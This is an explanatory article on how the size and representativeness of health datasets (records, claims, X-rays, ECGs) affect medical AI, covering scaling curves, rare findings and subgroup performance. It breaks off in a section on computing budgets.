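# Size and Representativeness of Health Datasets for Training Medical AI, and the Problem of Rare Symptom Combinations

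## Health datasets and how medical AI learns from them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates something about a patient, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung or how likely a heart attack is in the next three years. Most current systems learn to do this from past cases, called training data. Developers collect the records, images or test results of many earlier patients, and a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, until the model's outputs fit what happened to those patients. The size and representativeness of the training data matter a great deal for later patients. Representativeness means how well the patients in the data match, or at least cover, the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

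### The main kinds of health data

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient, including visits, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and notes. In a simple risk model, one training example is one patient at one date. Everything on file before that date is the input, and a later event, such as a return to hospital within 30 days, is the answer. Newer models learn from the whole history. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, put each patient's events in chronological order and trained a family of models, Comet, to predict the next event from earlier ones. Their data came from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from health systems that use software from the American company Epic. The data average nearly 1,000 events per patient, and almost every event can serve as an answer.

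Insurance claims are the bills that providers send to insurers. They carry standard codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, so a training example looks much like one from a health record without the laboratory values and notes. Claims can follow a patient from one provider to the next. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* reports that, because claims exist for payment, they omit services that nobody bills for, some codes make patients look sicker than they are, and people without stable insurance go missing from the data. *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data* explains that claims also generally lack the detailed test results needed to diagnose mild cognitive impairment.

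In imaging, a training example is usually a picture with one or more labels. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) presents 377,110 X-ray images from a Boston hospital. Two programs produced the labels by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 categories, such as fracture or pneumonia. A radiologist then labelled 687 reports by hand as a check. When the software picked up a mention of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), it was right 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the rarest label, a catch-all for other disease of the lung's lining.

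In datasets of heart tracings, or electrocardiograms (ECGs), each example is likewise one recording plus a cardiologist's reading. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 2,735,269 tracings from a Brazilian telehealth network, each with at least one of 66 diagnostic labels.

Research cohorts differ from all of these because people volunteer for them and staff measure everyone in the same way. Each training example is one volunteer, often with years of follow-up. UK Biobank, one of the most widely used cohorts, invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*). Only 4.4% of the volunteers reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of eligible people in the census (*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection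 bias due to volunteering*).

### Fitting, testing and overfitting

A model is fitted by reducing its loss, a score for how wrong its predictions are. In the most common version, if the model gave probability *p* to what really happened, the loss for that case is −log(*p*). If a patient died, a model that put the risk of death at 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 for that patient, and one that put it at 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. The computer changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all the training cases. Comet is trained the same way to predict the next event in a patient's record.

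A model can also lower its loss by fitting chance patterns in the particular patients it learns from, which is called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They took 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial, of whom 3,089 died in hospital within 28 days, and fitted a model using age, sex, blood pressure, a coma score and ten variables of pure noise. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). With all the patients, the AUROC was 0.815.

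They then drew repeated samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, fitted the model to each sample and tested it on the same patients. In the small samples the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was far too high. A sample of 200 contains only about 31 deaths, and ten columns of noise can easily correlate with 31 deaths by chance. In very large samples the overestimate nearly disappeared.

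The remedy is to evaluate the model on test data from other patients. Each patient's images must all go in the same set, because two X-rays of the same chest are nearly the same example. Johnson and colleagues did this when they put 64,586 patients in their training set, 500 in a validation set and 293 in a test set. For small datasets, Collins and colleagues advise against a random split because it leaves too few patients for either training or testing. They prefer to fit the model on all the patients, then estimate how much this overstates its performance by refitting it on many random resamples of the data.

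### How to read the performance figures

A model gives each patient a probability, and a doctor acts if it passes some threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real case, a model named ADNEX that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They checked it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and flagged every woman whose risk came out at 10% or more. The first column below gives the result. The second applies the same error rates to an imaginary 100,000 people among whom 1 in 1,000 has the condition. (Nobody proposes to use ADNEX that way; the point is the arithmetic.)

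| | ADNEX study, 894 women | 100,000 people, 1 in 1,000 ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 414 | 95 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 5 |
| Healthy (or benign) and flagged | 164 | about 35,600 |
| Healthy (or benign) and not flagged | 296 | about 64,300 |
| Sensitivity: share of the ill whom the model flags | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity: share of the healthy whom it leaves alone | 64% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value: share of the flagged who are ill | 72% | 0.27% |

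The AUROC of ADNEX was 0.91, and it would be 0.91 in the second column too, because AUROC compares one ill person with one healthy person at a time and so doesn't depend on how many healthy people there are. A better model helps, but most of the people it flags are still healthy. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% has an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width. It would flag 5,075 of the 100,000 people, of whom 80, or 1 in 63, are ill.

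The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) makes this problem visible. The curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold. A model that guesses at random has a PR-AUC equal to the share of patients who are ill, which is 0.001 in the example. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on their heart tracings and report an average AUROC of 0.978 and an average PR-AUC of 0.561 across the 66 labels. PR-AUC was 0.074 for a rhythm disorder present in 0.3% of the test tracings. Rarity alone does not explain this low score, because PR-AUC was 0.647 for a type of heart attack present in 0.4%. These last two estimates are imprecise because they rest on a few dozen test cases at most.

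*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes many researchers' conclusion that PR-AUC is the better measure for rare conditions. It proves that correcting any one ranking mistake between patients with neighbouring scores raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas PR-AUC rises more when the mistake is among the high scores. High scores come mostly from groups in which the disease is common. In one of the paper's simulations, 5% of one group and 1% of the other had the condition. Selecting models by PR-AUC improved results for the first group but lowered AUROC for the second, while selecting by AUROC improved results for both. Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUROC as a measure of ranking, but agree that it is not enough on its own. For a patient group with few cases, it is sensible to look at that group's own figures, including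 the counts of missed cases and false alarms.

These ranking measures do not assess calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it puts at 20% risk will have the condition. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. The study found 23% more malignant tumours than the model's unaltered probabilities predicted. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a strict form of calibration, in which the risks are right for every combination of patient characteristics, and call it practically unachievable.

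### What "size" counts

Comet's dataset covers 118 million patients and contains 8.5 billion visits and other encounters, 115 billion medical events and 151 billion tokens. A token is the smallest unit that such a model reads. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) introduced Comet's successor, in which the drug code for low-dose aspirin takes up three tokens. A model can process more tokens in training than its dataset contains, because it can go over the same records many times. The largest Comet model processed 1.7 trillion.

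That list omits the number of patients who had a particular disease, which is often the most important figure for a model of that disease. A million general records contain about 100 cases of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A specialist clinic with 5,000 patients may have 500 cases, and a model of that disease will usually learn more from the clinic's records. Statisticians have long paid attention to the number of cases. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a reporting guideline, describes overfitting in terms of too few outcome events for the number of candidate inputs. An old rule of thumb is to have ten events per input. The 14 inputs in the trauma example would therefore require 140 deaths, or about 920 patients.

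Only 9 of the 119 prediction model studies reviewed in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* justified their sample size. Researchers also disagree about how many people a model needs. In one test in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, 100 people were enough to train a machine learning model, while a standard formula from regression statistics gave a minimum of 3,667.

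A very large dataset can also lose its rare events before training starts. Nagarathnam and colleagues had records from more than 300 million patients, but gave a procedure its own token only if it occurred at least 10,000 times. This rule was looser than the previous one and brought in stem cell transplants. A procedure below the threshold still has no token, so the model cannot learn when it tends to happen.

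### Three meanings of "representative"

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, who in 1979 found six uses of the word "representative", one of which was only praise. Three meanings matter for medical data. An example that shows how much they differ is a region where 1% of people belong to a minority group and researchers have the budget for 10,000 records.

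If 1% of a population belongs to a minority, a sample of 10,000 people that matches the population's proportions contains 100 people from the minority. If the sample has to cover every group, the researchers set a minimum number for each. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) uses 100 per group as its example, which the proportional sample would just meet. A minimum of 500 would mean deliberately including extra minority patients. Equal representation means 5,000 from each group. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) calls such data "user-representative sets", a term coined by the researchers Buolamwini and Raji. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 in both groups, the expected number of minority patients with the disease is 0.1 in the proportional sample, 0.5 with a minimum of 500, and 5 with equal representation.

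A miniature of the population gives correct averages for it, while a sample with extra minority patients does so only after reweighting. But small groups remain a small share of a miniature, however large it is. Equal numbers from each group help most with the minority but are the hardest to collect, especially when several characteristics matter at once. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that could handle only one characteristic at a time because the subcategories had too few pictures.

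Size does not produce any of the three. In *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, Chiolero (2026) describes a survey of American Facebook users in early 2021 that drew 250,000 responses a week but overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A carefully sampled panel of about 1,000 people a week came close to the official figure.

### The claim that larger datasets reach rare patients

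Many people who build large health datasets expect them to solve the problem of patients who rarely appear in the data. In King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), Chris Tomlinson of University College London argued that a model can benefit patients with every condition only if its training data include those conditions, and that national data make this possible, "particularly for minority groups and rare diseases". He was discussing Foresight, a model trained on the records of 57 million people in England, which is now on hold according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025) reasonably warns against expecting a tool to work well for people who are grossly under-represented in its training data. However, including some of those people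 does not guarantee that the tool will work well for them.

The general claim is that larger and more diverse datasets let a model find patterns in patients who are seldom observed. This combines two claims: that more data improves performance, and that the improvement reaches rare patients. Evidence for the first comes from learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training cases. A single overall score cannot show the second. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 8% in the 99% of patients who belong to well-recorded groups, and rises from 30% to 35% in the remaining 1%. The overall error rate still falls, from 10.2% to about 8.3%. Nagarathnam and colleagues, whose model draws on one of the largest collections of health records in the world, call for further checks of its performance by patient subgroup and by how often an event occurs.

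## How accuracy grows as images and heart tracings are added

Researchers draw a learning curve by training the same model on increasingly large samples and testing each version on the same held-out patients. For medical images and heart tracings, accuracy usually climbs steeply over the first few thousand cases, then keeps rising more and more slowly. A team can use a short formula that describes this curve to estimate how much accuracy more data would add before collecting it.

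### The formula and its terms

error = *a* · *n*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *n* is the number of training cases. The error can be any measure that falls as a model improves, such as the share of wrong answers, the loss, or 1 minus the AUROC. The floor, *c*, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The rest, *a* · *n*^(−*b*), is the error that more data can remove. The coefficient *a* scales this removable error, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly it shrinks. With *k* times as much data, the removable error falls to *k*^(−*b*) of what it was.

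If *b* is 0.3, ten times as much data leaves 10^(−0.3), or about 50%, of the removable error. Suppose the floor is 0.05 and a model has an error of 0.25 after 1,000 patients, which makes *a* about 1.59. The error would then be about 0.15 after 10,000 patients and 0.10 after 100,000.

| Patients | Removable error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
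| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The first 9,000 extra patients cut the error by 0.10 and the last 900,000 cut it by 0.025, so on average each early patient reduced the error 400 times as much as each late one. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, use the same arithmetic and show how much the benefit of more data depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase in data still leaves 79% of the removable error, and halving that error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

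A curve that stops at small sample sizes cannot determine the floor. For example, a formula with no floor and an exponent of 0.22 fits the first two rows of the table exactly, but it predicts an error of 0.054 at a million patients, when the true figure is 0.075.

Medical researchers have fitted such curves for about a decade. In *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning system ...?* (2015), Cho, Lee and colleagues trained a network on 5 to 200 CT images to recognise the body part shown, then extrapolated the curve to estimate how many images a target accuracy would need. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained a network on 128,175 photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye disease. When they repeated the training on smaller samples, performance levelled off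 at about 60,000 images.

### What sets the floor

Wrong labels are one reason accuracy can stop rising as cases are added. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 5% errors, however many cases it was trained on. In the training data, random labelling mistakes slow learning but tend to cancel out in a large dataset, whereas a model will copy a mistake that doctors make consistently.

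Medical labels are noisy enough to matter. Several cardiologists read each of the 8,475 heart tracings in the CODE-II test set and agreed completely on 74%. Abreu and colleagues settled the rest by majority rule. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report low scores for several chest X-ray findings and suspect that noisy labels are responsible. Radiologists disagree with one another, some reports contain errors, and the language model that turned the reports into labels added more errors.

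Other errors remain because the input does not contain the answer. A heart tracing can suggest a heart attack or too much potassium in the blood, but Abreu and colleagues point out that doctors need other tests to confirm either. The team therefore defined most of the CODE-II labels as patterns readers can see in the tracing, which should give a lower error floor than labels for the underlying diseases.

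Part of the floor, *c*, depends on the size of the model. Li and colleagues use a longer formula, loss = *E* + *A* · *N*^(−*α*) + *B* · *D*^(−*β*), where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training records. If a team adds data without changing the model, the first two terms stay constant and together make up *c*. A larger model may therefore lower a floor that seemed to be set by the data.

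In *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification*, Rodrigo González, Gvinianidze and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline the heart in ultrasound images. They left the smallest networks out of their fit because extra images did not improve them at all. For the others, they fitted a related formula to training runs with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images and predicted the loss at 10,000. The predictions ranked the networks almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.95), but the predicted losses themselves were less reliable. The exponent was 0.249, which means that halving the part of the loss that more images can remove takes about 16 times as many images. The 10,000 images came from only about 400 patients, and adding an image of a new patient probably improves a model more than adding another image of a patient already in the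 dataset.

### Heart tracings

Abreu and colleagues trained their model on samples of between 1,000 and 1,050,000 patients, three times at each size. Performance rose sharply up to about 15,000 patients and slowly after that. The team has also prepared a public subset of 15,000 patients. A model trained on this subset reached an average AUROC of 0.951 across the 66 diagnoses and an average PR-AUC of 0.410. The model trained on the full dataset, which has about 140 times as many patients, reached the 0.978 and 0.561 given earlier.

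The size of the later gains depends on the measure. The extra two million patients added less than 0.03 to the AUROC, but the ranking error (1 minus the AUROC) fell from 0.049 to 0.022, and PR-AUC rose by more than a third. Abreu and colleagues conclude that most of the attainable performance can be reached with far less data than they had. That is fair for AUROC, but the rise in PR-AUC means noticeably fewer false alarms for the same number of detected cases.

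Cardiologists' labels are expensive, so many teams first train a model on unlabelled tracings, for example by hiding part of a tracing and making the model fill it in. They then fit a small classifier on top with labelled cases. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) compared five such pretraining methods on samples of 18,000 to 753,000 tracings and on a full set of 11 million. With the two best methods, the removable part of the pretraining loss fell as a power of the number of tracings, with exponents of 0.189 and 0.062. Halving it would therefore take about 39 times as much data with the first method and about 70,000 times as much with the second.

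Al-Masud and Strodthoff directly compared pretraining loss with diagnostic error on three datasets, and lower loss went with fewer errors on all three. When they plotted diagnostic error against the number of tracings, the curve was regular for one German dataset, but results were mixed for the others.

Among published models of heart tracings, performance shows no clear trend with model size, and one model with 3.8 million parameters matches or beats some that are more than 20 times larger. Because these models also differ in design and training method, Li and colleagues trained over 120 models of their own on up to 90% of CODE, the Brazilian network's earlier collection of 2.3 million tracings. Models trained on labels gained mostly from more data and little from extra parameters, while models pretrained without labels gained from both. On tracings from other sources, pretraining without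 labels also had a data exponent up to 16 times higher than training on labels, meaning its performance improved faster as data was added.

The number of labelled patients can matter more than the amount of unlabelled recording. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, trained more than 100 models, called Aether, on hospital recordings of signals such as heart tracings. They then used them to predict eight outcomes, including sepsis and death, with between about 1,500 and 7,100 labelled patients per outcome. The average ranking error fitted this formula:

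error = 1 / (2 + *P*^0.296 / (*A* · *N*^(−0.513) + *B* · *D*^(−0.050)))

*P* is the number of labelled patients, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the hours of recording. With no labelled patients, the formula gives an error of 1/2, the same as random guessing. Starting from an error of 0.32, ten times as many labelled patients would lower it to about 0.24, while ten times as many hours of recording would lower it to 0.31 at best, because the exponent on hours is only 0.050.

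More hours of recordings still help if the increase is large enough. With 36.3 million hours instead of 120,000, one Aether model was predicted to need 61% fewer labelled patients to reach the same error. However, the team had only about 398,000 hours of distinct recordings and reached the larger figure by repeating them about 90 times. The result is therefore weak evidence of what recordings from new patients would add. The formula also sets no lower limit on error, so it cannot hold indefinitely.

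### Chest X-rays from 30,000 to 3.5 million

Ilse and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, studied the effect of more images by continuing to train two openly released models on the clinic's own X-rays. MedImageInsight learns by matching images to written reports, and RAD-DINO learns from images alone. The team used sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million images, each containing all the smaller ones.

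Both methods had the same computing time at each dataset size, so the comparison between them is fair. But that time grew from 20 minutes for the smallest dataset to 41 hours for the largest, so the curves show the combined effect of more images and more computation.

The team then froze each model and trained a small classifier on top of it to detect 19 findings, plus a label for normal images. The average PR-AUC followed 0.447 · *x*^0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.466 · *x*^0.004 for RAD-DINO, where *x* is the number of images. These exponents describe a rising score, so they can't be compared with *b* above. Ten times as many images raise the score by about 3% for MedImageInsight and 1% for RAD-DINO. At 3.5 million images, MedImageInsight scored 0.528, compared with 0.503 for the released version. If the trend continued, 3.5 billion images would bring it to about 0.57. Ilse and colleagues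 accept that improving the average may take billions of images, and recommend choosing data for the weak and under-represented tasks instead.

Some tasks were still improving at 3.5 million images and others had stopped:

| Task | What happened as images were added |
|---|---|
| Detecting 19 findings on Mayo X-rays | Steady rise up to 3.5 million, about three times faster for MedImageInsight |
| Detecting whether a tube or catheter is present | MedImageInsight levelled off sooner than RAD-DINO |
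| Outlining tubes on a public dataset | RAD-DINO was still improving; its outlining error for feeding tubes fell by over a third compared with the released version |
| Naming findings in a generated report | Nearly steady rise |
| Noticing misplaced tubes in a generated report | Levelled off quickly |
| Detecting findings on 9,000 public X-rays from Vietnam | RAD-DINO got worse, from 0.602 to 0.577 |

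Ilse and colleagues suggest that the score for misplaced tubes levelled off because only about 12% of the cases have one. They attribute the fall on the Vietnamese images to a difference between those images and Mayo's.

The study's best-known finding is that 30,000 local images can be enough to beat an openly released model, as they were for MedImageInsight on rib fractures. RAD-DINO needed 100,000 images, and so did MedImageInsight to detect tubes unless it also had labels for them. For generated reports, it took a million or more images to beat the released models on one of the main measures.

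The comparison also overstates what a small hospital could achieve. The released models had already been trained on at least 500,000 chest X-rays, and the classifier on top was always trained on about 1.5 million labelled Mayo images, even when the model below it was further trained on only 30,000. A hospital with 30,000 X-rays would not have those labels. The result still shows that a modest amount of local data can improve a model already trained on many X-rays.

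### Multimodal models, pathology and CT

Accuracy can also level off as training data grows for models that handle both images and text. In *Lingshu*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) further trained a general model with 7 billion parameters on medical images, captions, and question-answer pairs. As they raised the share of the data used from 0% to 100%, average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions rose from 52% to 62%. Most of the gain came from the first quarter of the data, and accuracy levelled off between 75% and 100%. It levelled off earliest on questions that depend mainly on looking at an image, such as those about tissue slides. On a harder set that needs more medical knowledge, accuracy was still improving when all the data was used.

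This plateau is partly a limit of the model, since a version with 32 billion parameters reached 66.6% with the same training recipe. The kind of data also mattered, and a curve that adds more of the same mixture cannot show which kind is lacking. When Xu and colleagues left out 173,000 medical texts, a small part of the total, accuracy fell clearly on five of the seven sets. Leaving out 2.7 million medical images with text cut the score on tissue-slide questions from 61.9% to 45.2% but made no difference on a set of university-level questions.

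Evidence from pathology is harder to interpret because many comparisons are between published models that differ in method as well as data. *DaX* (2026) compares pathology models on 161 tasks and treats large-scale training as an important driver of performance, yet cites earlier benchmarks in which training set size did not correlate strongly with results. A review, *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), describes a small model trained on 4 million image patches that beat a model trained on 350 times as many images in three outside groups of patients. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) separated the effect of data from that of method by varying the data for a single model. Performance kept improving, but the gains shrank as the data grew.

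*EUReCA* (2026) tested the effect of dataset size on cone-beam CT, which builds a three-dimensional scan from a set of X-ray views. It used nested sets of 250 to 9,804 scans and trained each model until it stopped improving, because a fixed amount of training would have been too much for the small sets and too little for the large ones. Image quality improved over the whole range, by 1.3 to 1.7 decibels, so 39 times as many scans cut the squared error by about a quarter to a third. The task was to rebuild an image, which needs no diagnosis from a doctor, so noisy labels do not set a floor on the error. Brain imaging models may also improve with more data. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) trained on 10%, 30% and 100% of its data and concluded that its model had not yet reached the limit of how much data it could use.

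### Curves for rare findings

Most of these curves average over many findings or tasks. The CODE-II curve gives each of the 66 diagnoses equal weight, so rare ones count, but Abreu and colleagues report separate scores for each diagnosis only for the full dataset. For three diagnoses, two uncommon rhythms and the effect of the heart drug digitalis, the model detected none of the test cases at the alarm thresholds the team had chosen on other data. Much lower thresholds caught some cases but also caused many more false alarms across the 66 diagnoses. Li, Bonassi and colleagues tested nine of the rarest diagnostic codes in an American hospital dataset, but they varied how many other diagnoses the model learned alongside them and kept the number of patients the same.

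Ilse and colleagues report scores for each X-ray finding before and after training on the 3.5 million images. These scores are the best evidence here that large datasets help with rare findings. MedImageInsight's PR-AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose by an average of 3.4 points for the four findings present in fewer than 1% of images, compared with 1.2 points for the four present in more than 10%. Its score for enlarged lymph nodes, the rarest finding at 0.35% of images, rose from 16.3 to 20.2.

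Those are still low scores, and rarity does not explain all of them. Air under the skin, present in 1.2% of images, scored 80.5, while congested blood vessels, present in 2.7%, scored 27.5. Scores also depend on how clearly a finding shows on the image and how consistently radiologists report it. Even the rarest finding had thousands of labelled examples, so the study provides no evidence about diseases with only a few dozen.

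Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, come closer to that situation. For each of 21 findings in the Boston X-ray collection, they trained small classifiers on 5 to 1,000 positive cases, with five normal images for every positive one, and repeated each run ten times. They then fitted a separate curve for each finding, AUROC = *α* − *β*/*n*^*γ*, where *n* counts only the positive cases. This is the formula above, flipped so that it rises with *n*. From the runs with few cases, they predicted how many cases it would take to reach an AUROC of 0.9. The table compares two of the models that supplied the image features. ResNet-50 was trained on everyday photographs, and XraySigLIP on about a million pairs of chest images and text.

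| Finding | ResNet-50: AUROC with all cases | ResNet-50: predicted cases for 0.9 | XraySigLIP: AUROC with all cases | XraySigLIP: predicted cases for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung fibrosis | 0.85 | 2,545 | 0.99 | 8 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.65 | over 1 million | 0.92 | 79 |
| Rib fracture | 0.60 | over 1 million | 0.87 | 92 |
| High blood pressure in the lungs | 0.56 | over 1 million | 0.86 | 1,461 |
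| Collarbone fracture | 0.56 | over 1 million | 0.73 | over 1 million |

Prior training on many X-rays cut the predicted number of cases needed to detect fluid around the heart from over a million to 79, which is encouraging for rare findings, but it did little for collarbone fractures. The number of cases needed therefore depends heavily on the finding and on what the model has already learned.

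The predictions deserve caution. The formula predicted that 92 rib fractures would be enough for an AUROC of 0.9, but the model reached only 0.87 with all the available cases, presumably many more than 92. Nechaev and colleagues also assumed that every finding could eventually reach an AUROC of at least 0.8. In addition, telling a finding from a normal image is easier than telling it from other diseases.

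The same problem arises with patient groups as with findings. In the Mayo data, 87% of patients are White, 3% are Black, and each of the other ethnic categories makes up 1% or less. If the nested sets kept these proportions, the smallest had about 900 images from Black patients and the largest about 105,000. In the test images, average PR-AUC was 3% lower for non-White patients than for White patients, and 5% lower in the two youngest age groups.

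Ilse and colleagues attribute the ethnic gap to the smaller number of non-White patients. Sample size cannot fully explain such gaps, because scores were 5% lower for outpatients, who make up 40% of the data, and 6% lower than the best for images from Fujifilm scanners, the most common make. PR-AUC also tends to be lower when a condition is rarer, and young people and outpatients probably have fewer findings to detect. The study breaks down results by patient group only for the released models and those trained on all 3.5 million images, so it has no learning curve for any group.

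## How accuracy grows in models trained on millions of patient records

The largest health-record models, such as Comet, learn from the records of more than 100 million patients. They are foundation models, trained once on a large general collection of data and then used for many tasks. Bigger versions usually predict better, but they normally have more parameters and longer training runs as well as more data, so one cannot tell from their higher scores how much the extra patients contributed.

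### From a record to a sequence of tokens

To train Comet, Waxler and colleagues replaced every event in a patient's timeline with one or more tokens from a fixed list of 7,105. Here is how that works for an invented patient:

| What the record contains | Tokens |
|---|---|
| White woman aged 62, first visit in 2014 | Sex; race; age 60–64; 40–44 years since 1970 |
| Start of an office visit to a diabetes specialist | Office visit starts; endocrinology |
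| Diagnosis E11.42, type 2 diabetes with nerve damage | E11; 42 |
| Long-term blood sugar test with a high result | Name of the test; ninth of ten result bands |
| Order for the drug metformin, code A10BA02 | A10; BA; 02 |
| End of the visit | Office visit ends |
| Four months with no events | 3–6 months |

Splitting the codes helps with rare diagnoses. The token E11 appears in the record of every patient with type 2 diabetes, so a model can learn something about a rare complication from all of them. With this method, 2,429 tokens cover the whole diagnosis system. Each of the 1,500 most common procedures gets a single token, and the rest get none. Those 1,500 make up 97.3% of all procedure records, so the model never receives the other 300 million or so.

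Comet loses some detail from patient records. Each of its ten result bands holds the same number of results, so a moderately high value and a dangerous one can get the same token. Comet's successor has 30 bands, with finer divisions at the extremes. Comet can also take in only 8,192 tokens at a time. The average patient has about 1,280, but the oldest part of a very long record is cut off.

The order of events matters because a model must not receive information from after the moment of prediction. The data include only the date of a diagnosis, so Comet's sequence places it at the start of the visit, before the tests that may have led to it. When Waxler and colleagues tested how early Comet could recognise a disease, they therefore stopped the input before the diagnoses of the visit in question.

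### Learning to predict the next event

Comet is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. At each position in the sequence it combines information from the earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others, and outputs a probability for every token on its list. The probability of a whole record is the product of these steps:

p(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = p(*x*₁) · p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · p(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

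The loss is again −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Comet's successor has a vocabulary of 14,704 tokens, so its loss would be 9.6 if it gave them all equal probability. Nagarathnam and colleagues aimed for a loss of about 1.0 in the model's first stage of training, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token.

Part of that success is easy to achieve. A result band always follows the name of a laboratory test, and once a doctor has recorded high blood pressure, it tends to reappear at later visits. A model can therefore lower its loss by repeating what is already in the record, which does not help it predict a new disease.

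Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving repeated events less weight in training in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*. They trained a model called RAVEN on the records of 901,769 patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, to predict all the events of a patient's next visit at once. They halved an event's weight in the loss for each time it had already occurred, so the fourth record of high blood pressure counted one eighth as much as the first. This raised the average AUROC for predicting new cases of seven diseases from 0.772 to 0.780 over two years, but only from 0.751 to 0.752 over five. Performance across all events fell because the model became worse at predicting repeated ones.

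### From simulated futures to a risk estimate

Comet turns next-event probabilities into a risk by simulation. The user supplies a patient's history up to today. The model draws the next token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the history, draws another, and continues until the time tokens add up to the period of interest. It repeats this many times, and the risk of an event is:

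risk = *E* / (*E* + *F*)

*E* is the number of simulated futures in which the event happens within the period, and *F* is the number that reach the end of the period without it. Suppose 60 simulations of a patient's next two years include 9 with heart failure and 45 that reach two years without it. The other 6 run out of tokens before either happens and don't count, so the estimated risk is 9/(9 + 45), or about 17%.

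This method gives imprecise estimates for rare events. With 60 simulations, the smallest nonzero risk it can estimate is about 1.7%, yet in Waxler and colleagues' six tests on new diseases, only 0.3% to 1.3% of patients developed the disease within two years. If a patient's true risk is 0.3%, there is an 84% chance that none of the 60 simulations contains the disease. Many patients therefore receive the same estimate of zero, even when one has several times the risk of another. In Comet's tests, accuracy rose with the number of simulations and began to level off at around 64. Predictions of new disease were the most sensitive to the number of simulations.

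Gao and colleagues compared RAVEN, which estimates risk in a single step, with three models that simulate patients' futures. RAVEN's average AUROC over two years was 0.780, while the simulating models scored between 0.626 and 0.662. Running up to 256 simulations did not close the gap. However, the simulating models were the team's own versions, and two of them moved forward in fixed three-month steps. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports simulated risks that closely matched observed rates without correction, whereas RAVEN's scores were poorly calibrated until Gao and colleagues adjusted them. The evidence does not show which approach is better.

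### Dividing a fixed computing budget

Developers have to choose a model's size and how many tokens it processes in training. The computation this takes is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, and is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a given amount of computation lets a model with 10 million parameters process 10 billion tokens, a model twice the size can process only about 5 billion.

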